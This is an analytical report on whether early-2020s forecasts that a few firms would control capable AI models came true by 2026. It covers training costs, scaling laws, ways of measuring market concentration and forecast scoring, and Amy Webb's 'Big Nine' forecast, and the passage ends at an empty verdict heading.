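# Early-2020s forecasts that a few firms would control capable AI models, scored against what happened by the end of 2026

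## Why scaling was expected to leave a few firms in control

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values (parameters), trained to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers do this by running an enormous body of writing through it and gradually changing the parameters to improve its predictions. A network that predicts text well enough can also translate, answer questions, write software and hold a conversation, and products such as ChatGPT are built on such models. A foundation model is a general model that others adapt to many uses, and a frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date.

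Between 2019 and 2022, many researchers, writers and executives came to expect that a few firms would control capable AI models, though some expected the opposite. Most of those who expected concentration reasoned from the same facts: better models cost more to train, the improvement was predictable, and few organisations could pay for the training.

### What a model costs to make and to run

GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI announced in May 2020, showed what it cost to train and run a large model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described a network of 175 billion parameters, ten times the size of any earlier model of its type. Its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Renting the machines cost at least $4.6 million, according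 to an estimate cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Running the trained model was far cheaper. Brown, Mann and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents.

Electricity alone understates the cost of using a model because it leaves out the cost of the chips. Price is a better guide. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of text from GPT-4o, roughly a novel's worth. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) says this was close to the company's own cost.

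The cost of training is harder to pin down because it depends on what is counted. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used up $40 million in hardware value and energy. Buying that hardware cost about $800 million. For the four models studied most closely, computing hardware made up 47–64% of the development cost, research staff 29–49% and energy only 2–6%. Experiments add much more. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released.

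Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, and Epoch AI, on a page it updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. The record cost of a single run has risen more slowly. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, it grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about twofold a year.

### How research became a purchase

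High cost alone does not explain why firms kept paying, since plenty of expensive research fails. What changed the calculation was a set of measurements known as scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and recorded each one's loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). The loss fell along smooth curves. When nothing else held the model back, it was proportional to

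- N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters,
- D^(−0.095), where D is the amount of training text,
- C^(−0.050), where C is training compute.

These relations held across several orders of magnitude, and the details of the network's design mattered little beside them.

The scaling-law exponents are small, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%. Ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%, and halving it would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise gives an improvement of a few percent for each doubling of model size or data.

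One reason to pay for a larger model was that a small gain on average can come with a large gain on a particular task. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, give the example of adding three-digit numbers. Models of GPT-3's type with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. The other reason was that performance kept improving on the same trend as models grew. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), admitted to having expected the returns to fade by about 100 billion parameters, and called the predictability "striking" after GPT-3 performed as the trend from smaller models had predicted.

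A developer could therefore train a series of small models, fit the line, read off the loss at a hundred times the compute, and estimate what that compute would cost before committing. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a shift from artisanal trial and error towards a "predictable engineering process" and argued that scaling laws "de-risk" large investments. The same method can also give a reason not to invest. In their tests, language models got steadily better at predicting people's film ratings as they grew, but the trend implied that matching the best specialised systems would take some 800 trillion parameters, more than 4,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. They judged such commercial use unlikely for several years.

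This argument has two limits. A scaling law predicts a model's average loss but not which abilities it will have, so the returns were less certain than the costs. The same predictability was also available to anyone with enough money. About a year after GPT-3, AI21 Labs in Israel, Baidu and Huawei in China, Naver in South Korea and others announced models of similar size. Scaling laws made capital a requirement for entry, but how many firms would enter depended on economics.

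### How many suppliers the market can carry

Training is a fixed cost that the developer pays once, however many people use the model, while the marginal cost of answering another question is low. A supplier with many customers can therefore spread the training cost more thinly and undercut a supplier with few. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) claims, based on this cost pattern, that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly.

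An economics paper on automation, *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), reduces the supplier's decision to one inequality. Let p be the price of a unit of use, c its marginal cost, U the total use the supplier expects over the model's life (with later use discounted) and F the cost of training. The supplier trains the model only if

(p − c) × U ≥ F.

Let M be the total margin in the market, meaning everything that customers pay above marginal cost over the life of one generation of models. If n equal suppliers share it, each collects M/n and stays in business only if M/n is at least F, so n can be no larger than M/F. If M is $1 billion and F is $100 million, the market can support at most ten suppliers. If F rises to $400 million, M/F is 2.5, so the limit is two.

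This core argument for concentration has a gap, because rising training costs do not reduce the number of suppliers if the market grows at the same pace. If the market M and the training cost F both grow 3.5-fold, to $3.5 billion and $1.4 billion, there is still room for two suppliers. If M only doubles while F grows 3.5-fold, there is room for one. If M grows faster than F, room can open for more. Forecasters in 2020 could see F but had to guess M. Even in 2023, the whole generative AI market was only about $3 billion, by an estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite.

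The model is also crude, and its simplifications can make its estimate of the number of survivors too high or too low. M depends on n, because rivals cut prices. Within 20 months of GPT-4's release, OpenAI had lowered the cost of a given amount of output by 92%, and Korinek and Vipra note that many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered their variable costs. If two suppliers sold identical models, each would undercut the other until price met marginal cost, M would fall to zero and neither would recover its training costs. The number of survivors should therefore be lower than M/F unless the products differ. It can be higher if a rich backer funds a supplier that is nowhere near recovering F. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 ranked among the top three labs' models on a leading comparison site. F also varies between firms. A pioneer pays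 for the experiments that fail, while a competitor who learns what worked could, as Epoch AI points out, reproduce the result for a fraction of the original spending.

Most importantly for the forecasts, not every customer needs the best model. The frontier keeps moving, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, such as GPT-3's, falls because chips get cheaper and training methods become more efficient. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic announced that it could match that model's performance for a tenth of the price.

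In the entry model, that rate would cut the cost of the $400 million training run above to $40 million after two years. If buyers worth $300 million of margin were content with a model of that standard by then, their business could support seven suppliers. At the original cost, it could not have supported even one.

Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which progress lets more organisations afford a given level of capability over time, and a performance effect, in which the same progress lets the biggest spenders get more for their money, so the leaders stay ahead even as everyone else advances. The value of their lead depends on the use. In tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, followers catch up and the lead stops mattering. But when customers compete head to head, as in financial trading, a slightly better model may be worth nearly the whole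 market. People who agreed on costs could therefore still disagree about concentration if they had different views of how many customers would accept a second-best model.

### How a capability leaves the firm that paid for it

So far every supplier has had to pay for training. There are two ways round that.

A trained model is a file of parameters. Gwern estimated that GPT-3's would have fitted on about $30 worth of hard drive. If the owner publishes the file, the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, whatever its licence. Customers can use a closed model only through the owner's products or its API, an interface for sending requests to a model they do not hold. For anyone who downloads an open-weight model, F is zero and only the running costs remain. The owner cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

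Korinek and Vipra give two reasons why Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave away its expensive Llama models. Meta earns its money from advertising, so a free model did not undercut its main business, and it had come late to language models and could not yet match the leaders. But a free model of decent quality limits what other firms can charge for models of similar quality. This lowers M for firms that depend on selling models, so it may reduce the number of sellers even as it increases the number of users.

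The other route, distillation, does not need the owner's consent. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Brown and colleagues mentioned it in 2020 as a way for developers to get cheaper models for particular tasks, but a rival with API access can collect outputs too. Stanford researchers did something like this in 2023 with Alpaca, a small Llama model that they trained further on text from an OpenAI model. Vipra and Korinek report later research finding that such imitations did well on general questions but lacked the breadth and depth of the leading models. On that evidence, distillation lowers a follower's F, but not to zero, and the size of the reduction has to be measured.

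### Four kinds of concentration

"A few firms will control AI" can mean several things, and the difference matters for judging whether a forecast came true.

- Concentration of frontier training is how few organisations can train a frontier model.
- Concentration of access is how few organisations control the use of models at a fixed capability level.
- Concentration of sales is how much of model revenue or usage goes to the largest suppliers.
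- Concentration of inputs is how few firms supply or own the chips, data centres and cloud capacity that models need.

Concentration of access, sales, frontier training and inputs can move in opposite directions. Suppose five labs sell equally good closed models and each has a fifth of the sales. One of them, which makes its money from advertising, publishes its weights. Nobody now needs a lab's permission to use a model of that standard, so concentration of access falls sharply. Two of the other labs cannot compete with a free product and give up. The last two train better models and split the paying customers equally, so sales and frontier training are both concentrated in two labs instead of five. If everyone who runs the free model rents the same make of chip from the same few cloud companies, concentration of inputs may rise too.

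The AI market was concentrated in some respects in 2023 and 2024. In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 labs with models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and several of those models were free to download. But OpenAI and its partner Microsoft received 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and OpenAI still had a clear lead in users and revenue a year later. Nvidia held an estimated 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips used to train and run the models.

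In 2026, revenue was still much more concentrated than capability. The United Nations University reports that in March the best models from six companies, including the Chinese firms Alibaba and DeepSeek, were within 25 points of each other in a ranking based on users' preferences. A 25-point gap means that users would prefer the higher-ranked model about 54% of the time. In October, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

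## How the forecasts are scored

Scoring a forecast fairly requires first working out what it claimed. A 2020 forecast that "a few companies will control AI," for example, could be judged right based on 2026 revenue figures or wrong based on how close the best models were to one another.

### From a remark to a forecast

People who write forecasting questions today decide in advance how the answers will be judged. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of exercises for testing and training AI forecasters, starts with identifying the exact event, the source that will measure it and the date, because a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero even if the reasoning is good. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that every key term needs a definition and that both yes and no must still be possible answers.

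Remarks in essays and interviews rarely come with any of this, so the scorer has to supply it afterwards. In an invented example, a chief executive tells a journalist in 2021 that only a few companies will control AI. The scorer first has to decide whose claim it is. If the executive is describing what other people fear, the forecast is theirs, if it is anyone's.

The date matters because a claim that is already true is not a forecast. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of how AI would develop, describes companies training models to follow a written specification. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project's own review, acknowledges that this was already true when the scenario was published. Many texts that people cite as forecasts of concentration have the same problem. "Only five firms can afford to train such models" describes the present, and it becomes a forecast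 if the writer adds that this will continue.

This report scores a forecast only if its wording commits the speaker to an outcome, as "will" and "probably" do. Warnings that something "could" happen, or that "there is a risk that" it will, may be reasonable and useful, but they are not scored because no later event can show that they were wrong.

Scoring a forecast also depends on the kind of concentration it predicted, the measure and the deadline. If the forecaster gave no deadline, the forecast is scored against the situation in December 2026, and the verdict is provisional.

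### Measuring "a few"

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the usual measure of how concentrated a market is. To calculate it, take each firm's market share as a percentage, square it and add up the squares. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, so a market with an index of 3,000 is as concentrated as one with about 3.3 equal firms.

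The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, treats a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Five equal-sized firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667, so where a forecaster gave no number, "a few" can be taken to mean five firms or fewer. This cutoff is a convention, and the American authorities have changed the threshold behind it, raising it to 2,500 in 2010 and returning it to 1,800 in 2023. Ferguson (2025), in *Merger Guidelines*, told Federal Trade Commission staff that the 2023 version still applied.

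The change in threshold affects how people describe AI. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts the HHI of the market for running language models at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, and calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated". That label is correct under the old threshold but wrong under the current one. An HHI of 2,086 is equivalent to a market split among just under five equal firms.

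The choice of what the shares measure makes a much bigger difference. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted relationships between AI organisations, such as supply deals, investments and partnerships, from more than 13,000 public documents. It defined a company's share as its fraction of all those relationships. For relationships involving AI models, the HHI was 0.036, which is 360 on the usual scale and equivalent to about 28 equal firms. But this counts OpenAI's customers as well as OpenAI, so the figure has little bearing on how many firms sell models.

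Even with sales data, the analyst has to decide whether to count partners as one firm. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models. If the firms with 40% and 30% of the market above were partners, counting them as one would add 2 × 40 × 30 = 2,400 to the index, bringing it to 5,400. The analyst also has to decide how to treat firms whose sales nobody reports. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, squares only the shares of named firms, which makes its result a lower bound. With only the two largest firms named, the example market would score 2,500. The true figure could be as high as 3,400 if a single firm held the remaining 30%.

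Liu, Ji and Lin (2026) show in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* that four such choices, all defensible, moved the HHI for the ownership of one cryptocurrency token from 109 to 2,336. One of the choices was whether to merge accounts that belong to the same owner. They recommend reporting a range, which is sensible for AI sales as well.

The HHI needs market shares, so it suits sales and inputs better than the other two kinds of concentration.

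| Kind of concentration | Measure | What control by a few firms means |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Number of organisations with a model close to the best | Five or fewer |
| Access | Whether an open-weight model has reached a fixed capability level, and the lag before it did | No open-weight model at that level, and five or fewer firms with a closed one |
| Sales | HHI, or the share of the largest suppliers | HHI above 1,800 |
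| Inputs | The same, for chips, data centres or cloud capacity | HHI above 1,800 |

### Scoring a probability

Forecasts that gave a probability can be scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

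If a forecaster's 70% events happen seven times in ten, the average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, modestly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. If the forecaster had exaggerated and said 90% for the same events, the average would be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. Forecasters therefore do best by giving the probability they believe.

Forecasts that are confident and wrong are penalized heavily. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people, some subject experts and some "superforecasters" with strong track records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. On a yes-or-no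 question, those probabilities would score about 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Ben Cottier's 2022 forecasts of how models spread came with probabilities, so the Brier score applies to them. Converting another writer's "probably" into 70% years later would be a mistake, because the score would then depend on the conversion. A similar problem arose with Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000*. A 2002 paper judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident because he took them to be 90–95% sure of each forecast. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), thought that 45% on interesting questions was respectable and that overconfidence was a separate fault.

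### Verdicts and the "no change" baseline

Forecasts without probabilities get one of four verdicts:

- Held: the outcome matches the claim on any reasonable measure.
- Held in part: the direction was right but the forecast missed a condition it had set, such as a size, a date or a named firm, or reasonable measures disagree.
- Failed: the outcome contradicts the claim.
- Too vague to score: no outcome could have contradicted the claim.

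Each forecast gets a separate verdict on each kind of concentration it addressed. A single overall grade would hide the most important cases, where a forecaster was right about sales but wrong about access.

The middle verdict, for forecasts that were partly right, is the easiest to abuse. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions a year and grades the previous year's itself. By the count on its predictions page, 33 of the 69 predictions graded by 2026 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partials get half credit. Of the ten 2025 predictions, two were hits and five were partials, a rate of 20%, or 45% with half credit. The report's own advice is to treat partials with suspicion.

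A forecast can also be right without showing much foresight. If one chipmaker already dominates a market, someone who predicts that it will still dominate in five years will usually be right. So each forecast should be compared with a "no change" forecast, which assumes that concentration stays as it was on the day the forecast was made. A forecast deserves much more credit if it was right where "no change" was wrong than if both were right.

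On the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by 2025, individual participants did not beat either a "no change" rule or a rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

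In AI the baseline is sometimes weak. A "no change" forecast in mid-2020 would have meant that OpenAI remained the only company with a language model of GPT-3's size, which stopped being true within about a year. Trend extrapolation can fall short too. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. But the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents expected would have reached only $19.2 billion even from an updated figure of $6.4 billion.

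### Where retrospectives go wrong

The most serious problem is choosing forecasts with hindsight. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls the essay's predictions "frighteningly accurate". They may well be accurate, but the magazine looked back at the essay after Kokotajlo had become famous as lead author of *AI 2027*. An equally careful essay that turned out wrong would have been less likely to attract an interviewer.

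Karnofsky tried to avoid this by picking people who were famous for something else. Arb Research collected and scored predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, most of them about events at least 30 years ahead. Leaving out the ambiguous ones, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty, meaning how far it departed from what people already expected. On the hard ones Asimov scored 48%, Clarke 58% and Heinlein 6%, so almost all of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy ones. Most of the predictions had no date, and Arb generally gave those the average horizon of the same author's dated ones, which is tolerable across hundreds of predictions but risky when scoring a single one.

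Arb marked Heinlein's 1949 statement that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years as incorrect, and a commenter on Karnofsky's essay cited that verdict as debatable. People first flew in space in 1961, so the dispute is over what Heinlein meant by space travel. The terms "control" and "capable models" are just as open to interpretation.

The best-known forecasts of concentration are also a biased sample, because people mostly quote the ones that look prescient or foolish. Also searching for forecasts that expected many developers reduces this bias but does not remove it. The share of well-known forecasts that came true is therefore a poor guide to how accurate forecasters were in general.

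A grader can also choose a favourable measure, even without meaning to. The AI Futures Project concluded that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Averaging by category gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. To its credit, the group rejected this more flattering method because it gave computing too much weight. *AI 2027* also described a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the group now estimates the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months.

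Some forecasts have not reached their deadlines. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by 2025, and the next batch is due in 2030. A forecast that misses its deadline can look better later. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. The report counted this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Forecasts can also do worse over longer periods. Karnofsky reports that about as many of Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true as false, but that among those for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. The fair approach is to hold forecasters to the deadlines they set and to record separately if the event came later.

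Forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict. If investors believe that only the richest labs will survive, they may fund only those labs and help make the forecast come true. A warning about concentration may instead persuade a government to pay for public computing, or a company to release its weights. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning, so a warning worded as a forecast still counts as failed if it prompted the action that prevented the outcome, though this does not mean that giving the warning was a mistake.

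## Amy Webb's nine companies, 2019

The American futurist Amy Webb published *The Big Nine* in March 2019, more than a year before GPT-3. She wrote that AI's destiny was "in the control of nine big corporations". Six were American (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple) and three were Chinese (Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent).

Researchers had not yet published the scaling laws, so Webb based her argument on what the nine already had rather than on the cost of training. VentureBeat's review, published the day the book came out, reported that a year earlier she had credited them with the most control over cloud computing, research, data and the popular frameworks (software toolkits for building AI systems). In an interview for GZERO Media's *Big Brother is Watching You*, she granted that there were other players. She said she had left out Huawei because it made components, whereas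 the nine had most of the patents, the best talent and university partnerships, and chips of their own design.

### What can be scored

The claim "Nine companies control AI" only describes 2019. But Webb also said that the nine were building the future of AI, and she warned that "AI is rapidly concentrating power among the few", in a passage from her book that Morris quotes in *The Big Nine*. This implies a forecast that the same nine would go on developing the leading AI systems. CoinDesk reported that the same companies were also central to her 2020 trend report.

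The book also contains three scenarios (optimistic, pragmatic and catastrophic) that run to 2069. One section of the pragmatic scenario is titled "2049: And Then There Were Five". According to Principus' *The Big Nine*, a reader's long summary, the five are the remaining firms of the six American ones. Facebook is out, Microsoft maintains legacy systems, and the strongest alliances are Google with IBM and Amazon with Apple. In the catastrophic scenario, Google, Apple and Amazon dominate American AI, and Microsoft and IBM are minor players.

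Nobody can score events set in 2049 or 2069 yet, and Webb did not offer them as predictions. In HuffPost UK's *Is The Answer To Facebook Google Amazon, More Facebook Google Amazon?*, she called it "mathematically impossible" to predict the future, but she said the pragmatic and catastrophic scenarios were a lot more likely than the optimistic one. In Principus' account of those two scenarios, every dominant American firm comes from the original six. So, as in the near-term forecast, the list might shrink but no newcomer joins it.

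### How seven newcomers got in

In December 2026 the strongest public models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and only Google was on Webb's list. A wider group of leading developers would add xAI, Meta (Facebook's name since 2021), Mistral in France, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in China. Three of those ten, Google, Meta and Alibaba, were on the list.

OpenAI was the only newcomer Webb could easily have anticipated, since it had announced GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, a month before her book appeared. Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, was founded three months after the book came out, and the other five newcomers were founded in 2021 or later.

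| Developer | Founded | First model close to the leaders | Raised by then | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | GPT-3, May 2020 | $1 billion pledged by Microsoft, plus about $130 million in donations | Microsoft's cloud |
| Zhipu | June 2019 | GLM-4.5, July 2025 | At least 2.5 billion yuan (about $340 million) | Nvidia chips, later Huawei's too |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude 3, March 2024 | More than $7 billion, including pledges | Google's and Amazon's clouds |
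| xAI | March 2023 | Grok-2, August 2024 | About $6 billion | Rented capacity, then its own data centre in Memphis |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | At least $1.3 billion | Rented capacity, some of it from Alibaba |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | About €490 million | Smaller cloud firms and a public supercomputer in Italy |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Nothing from outside its parent, a hedge fund | The parent's own Nvidia chips |

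"Close to the leaders" is a judgement, and a stricter reader could move some of these dates by a year. Zhipu, for instance, had published a 130-billion-parameter model in 2022 that roughly matched GPT-3, two years after GPT-3 came out. The sums of money depend less on that judgement. They were large for start-ups, but venture investors, one billionaire or a successful hedge fund could supply them, so the money did not have to come from a company on the list.

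Most of the barriers Webb cited turned out to be weaker than they looked. The nine companies did a great deal of the research but published much of it. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, in a paper that anyone could read. Google and Facebook also gave away their machine-learning frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, and OpenAI standardised on PyTorch in 2020.

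Webb thought the data that mattered would be customer records, which she expected Google, Amazon and Apple to combine into one file on each person. GPT-3 instead learned mostly from web pages and books, which outsiders could also collect.

Observatory's *How the Rise of Generative AI Rewrote the Rules for Tech Startups* describes Google and Facebook hoarding researchers, with top people earning $1 million a year or more. Some of them later left to start rivals. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. According to Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, the company employs a large portion of the team that built Meta's early Llama models.

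Cloud computing, her remaining ground, held up much better. It is the basis of the best defence of the forecast.

### How the nine fared as developers

Google is the clear success. It was slow to turn its research into a chatbot, but its Gemini models have since caught up with OpenAI's. Alibaba has done nearly as well in China, and its Qwen models are among the best developed there. In July 2024, Meta gave away the weights of Llama 3.1, a model near the frontier. Llama 4 disappointed developers the following year, and Meta then spent heavily on a new research team.

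Microsoft and Amazon have done better from other companies' models than from their own. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, notes that Microsoft set up its own AI arm under Mustafa Suleyman, who had run the start-up Inflection. Amazon has its Nova models. Neither company has led the field with its own models, but both earn money when customers buy newcomers' models through their clouds.

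Baidu released its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, ahead of its large Chinese rivals, and then fell behind Alibaba and DeepSeek. Tencent trains its own Hunyuan models, but in February 2025 it added DeepSeek's R1 to its chatbot. IBM sells small models to businesses and is not competing at the frontier.

Apple is furthest from where Webb put it. Her pragmatic and catastrophic scenarios both make it one of the dominant American firms. Stratechery concluded in 2025 that Apple would have to commit to a partner or make a major acquisition, with Mistral the best candidate. In January 2026 Apple announced that its next models would build on Google's Gemini.

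Of Webb's nine companies, Google and Alibaba have stayed at or near the front, Meta has been there intermittently, and the other six have not been there with their own language models for any length of time.

### Do the nine control the newcomers anyway?

Webb's defenders can accept all this and still argue that she was right about power. The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that large models need so much computing power that their developers depend on the companies that own the clouds, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google profit whichever model wins. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic are more like dependent customers of these companies than rivals to them. How far that is true depends on the terms of their deals.

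Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, is the best-documented case. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Neither company can vote its shares. The seven founders control Anthropic through one special share, which they hold jointly through a company they set up. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a contract caps Google's stake at 15%. Amazon also holds notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%, but it can convert them only while its stake is no more than 12%.

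The computing contracts bind Anthropic much more tightly. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports another $44.9 billion for Microsoft. The Google and Amazon minimums average about $17 billion and $11 billion a year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $11.6 billion. At that rate, the two minimums would take about 60% of Anthropic's revenue.

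Anthropic also sells through the cloud companies' marketplaces, which brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee and can see Anthropic's prices there. Google has further leverage because it can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic told investors that its partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and warned that they might put their own computing needs first.

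That dependence falls short of control. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in 2022, before Google or Amazon invested, with money from backers such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried. Amazon and Google had put in about $41 billion before the listing, roughly 30% of the $141.1 billion Anthropic had raised by June 2026. Anthropic can also use competition among its suppliers to bargain, and one of them, SpaceX, is outside the nine. The news digest Your AI Reference (2026) relays a CNBC report that Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. That is $15 billion a year, nearly as much as the Google minimum, although either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. xAI, a newcomer like Anthropic, built Colossus 1, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026.

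The defence is strongest for OpenAI's early years. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and provided the cluster on which Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3. OpenAI probably could not have trained that model on schedule without one of the nine. In return, Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's revenue, access to its intellectual property and the exclusive right to host its API, according to the AI Now Institute's description of the terms in force in 2025. Microsoft could also block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

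Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has loosened since then. OpenAI had already gained the right to buy computing elsewhere, and in October 2025 it completed the conversion, which left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, with Amazon pledging up to $50 billion of that. Money from the nine still matters a great deal to OpenAI, but it now comes from two companies that compete with each other.

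Alibaba paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of the Chinese start-up Moonshot in early 2024, reportedly providing part of it as cloud credits. This minority stake is the largest that any of the nine took in one of the seven newcomers. Alibaba and Tencent also invested in Zhipu, another Chinese start-up, alongside state-backed funds and other companies. Zhipu turned to Huawei after the United States put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and a year later it announced an image model trained entirely on Huawei's chips. Webb had left Huawei out of her nine as a maker of components.

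The defence mostly fails for the other three, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. Microsoft invested $16 million in Mistral, around 3% of what Mistral had raised by then, and made a deal to sell its models on Microsoft's cloud. xAI raised its money elsewhere and built its own data centre. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for its research and owned its chips. The AI Now Institute points to a widespread belief that DeepSeek distilled its model from OpenAI's o1, but that would make DeepSeek dependent on another newcomer.

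The institute also argues more generally that cheaper models like DeepSeek's increase demand for computing, so the cloud owners gain even from a rival they did not fund. They may well gain. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon recorded $62.9 billion in gains on its stakes in private companies between January and September 2026, mostly from Anthropic. But making money from an AI developer is different from having a say in what it builds. Webb claimed that the nine companies were themselves building the future of AI, and she worried about whose values and data would go into the systems. The people who decide that for Claude or DeepSeek's models do not work for any of the nine.

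### Verdict

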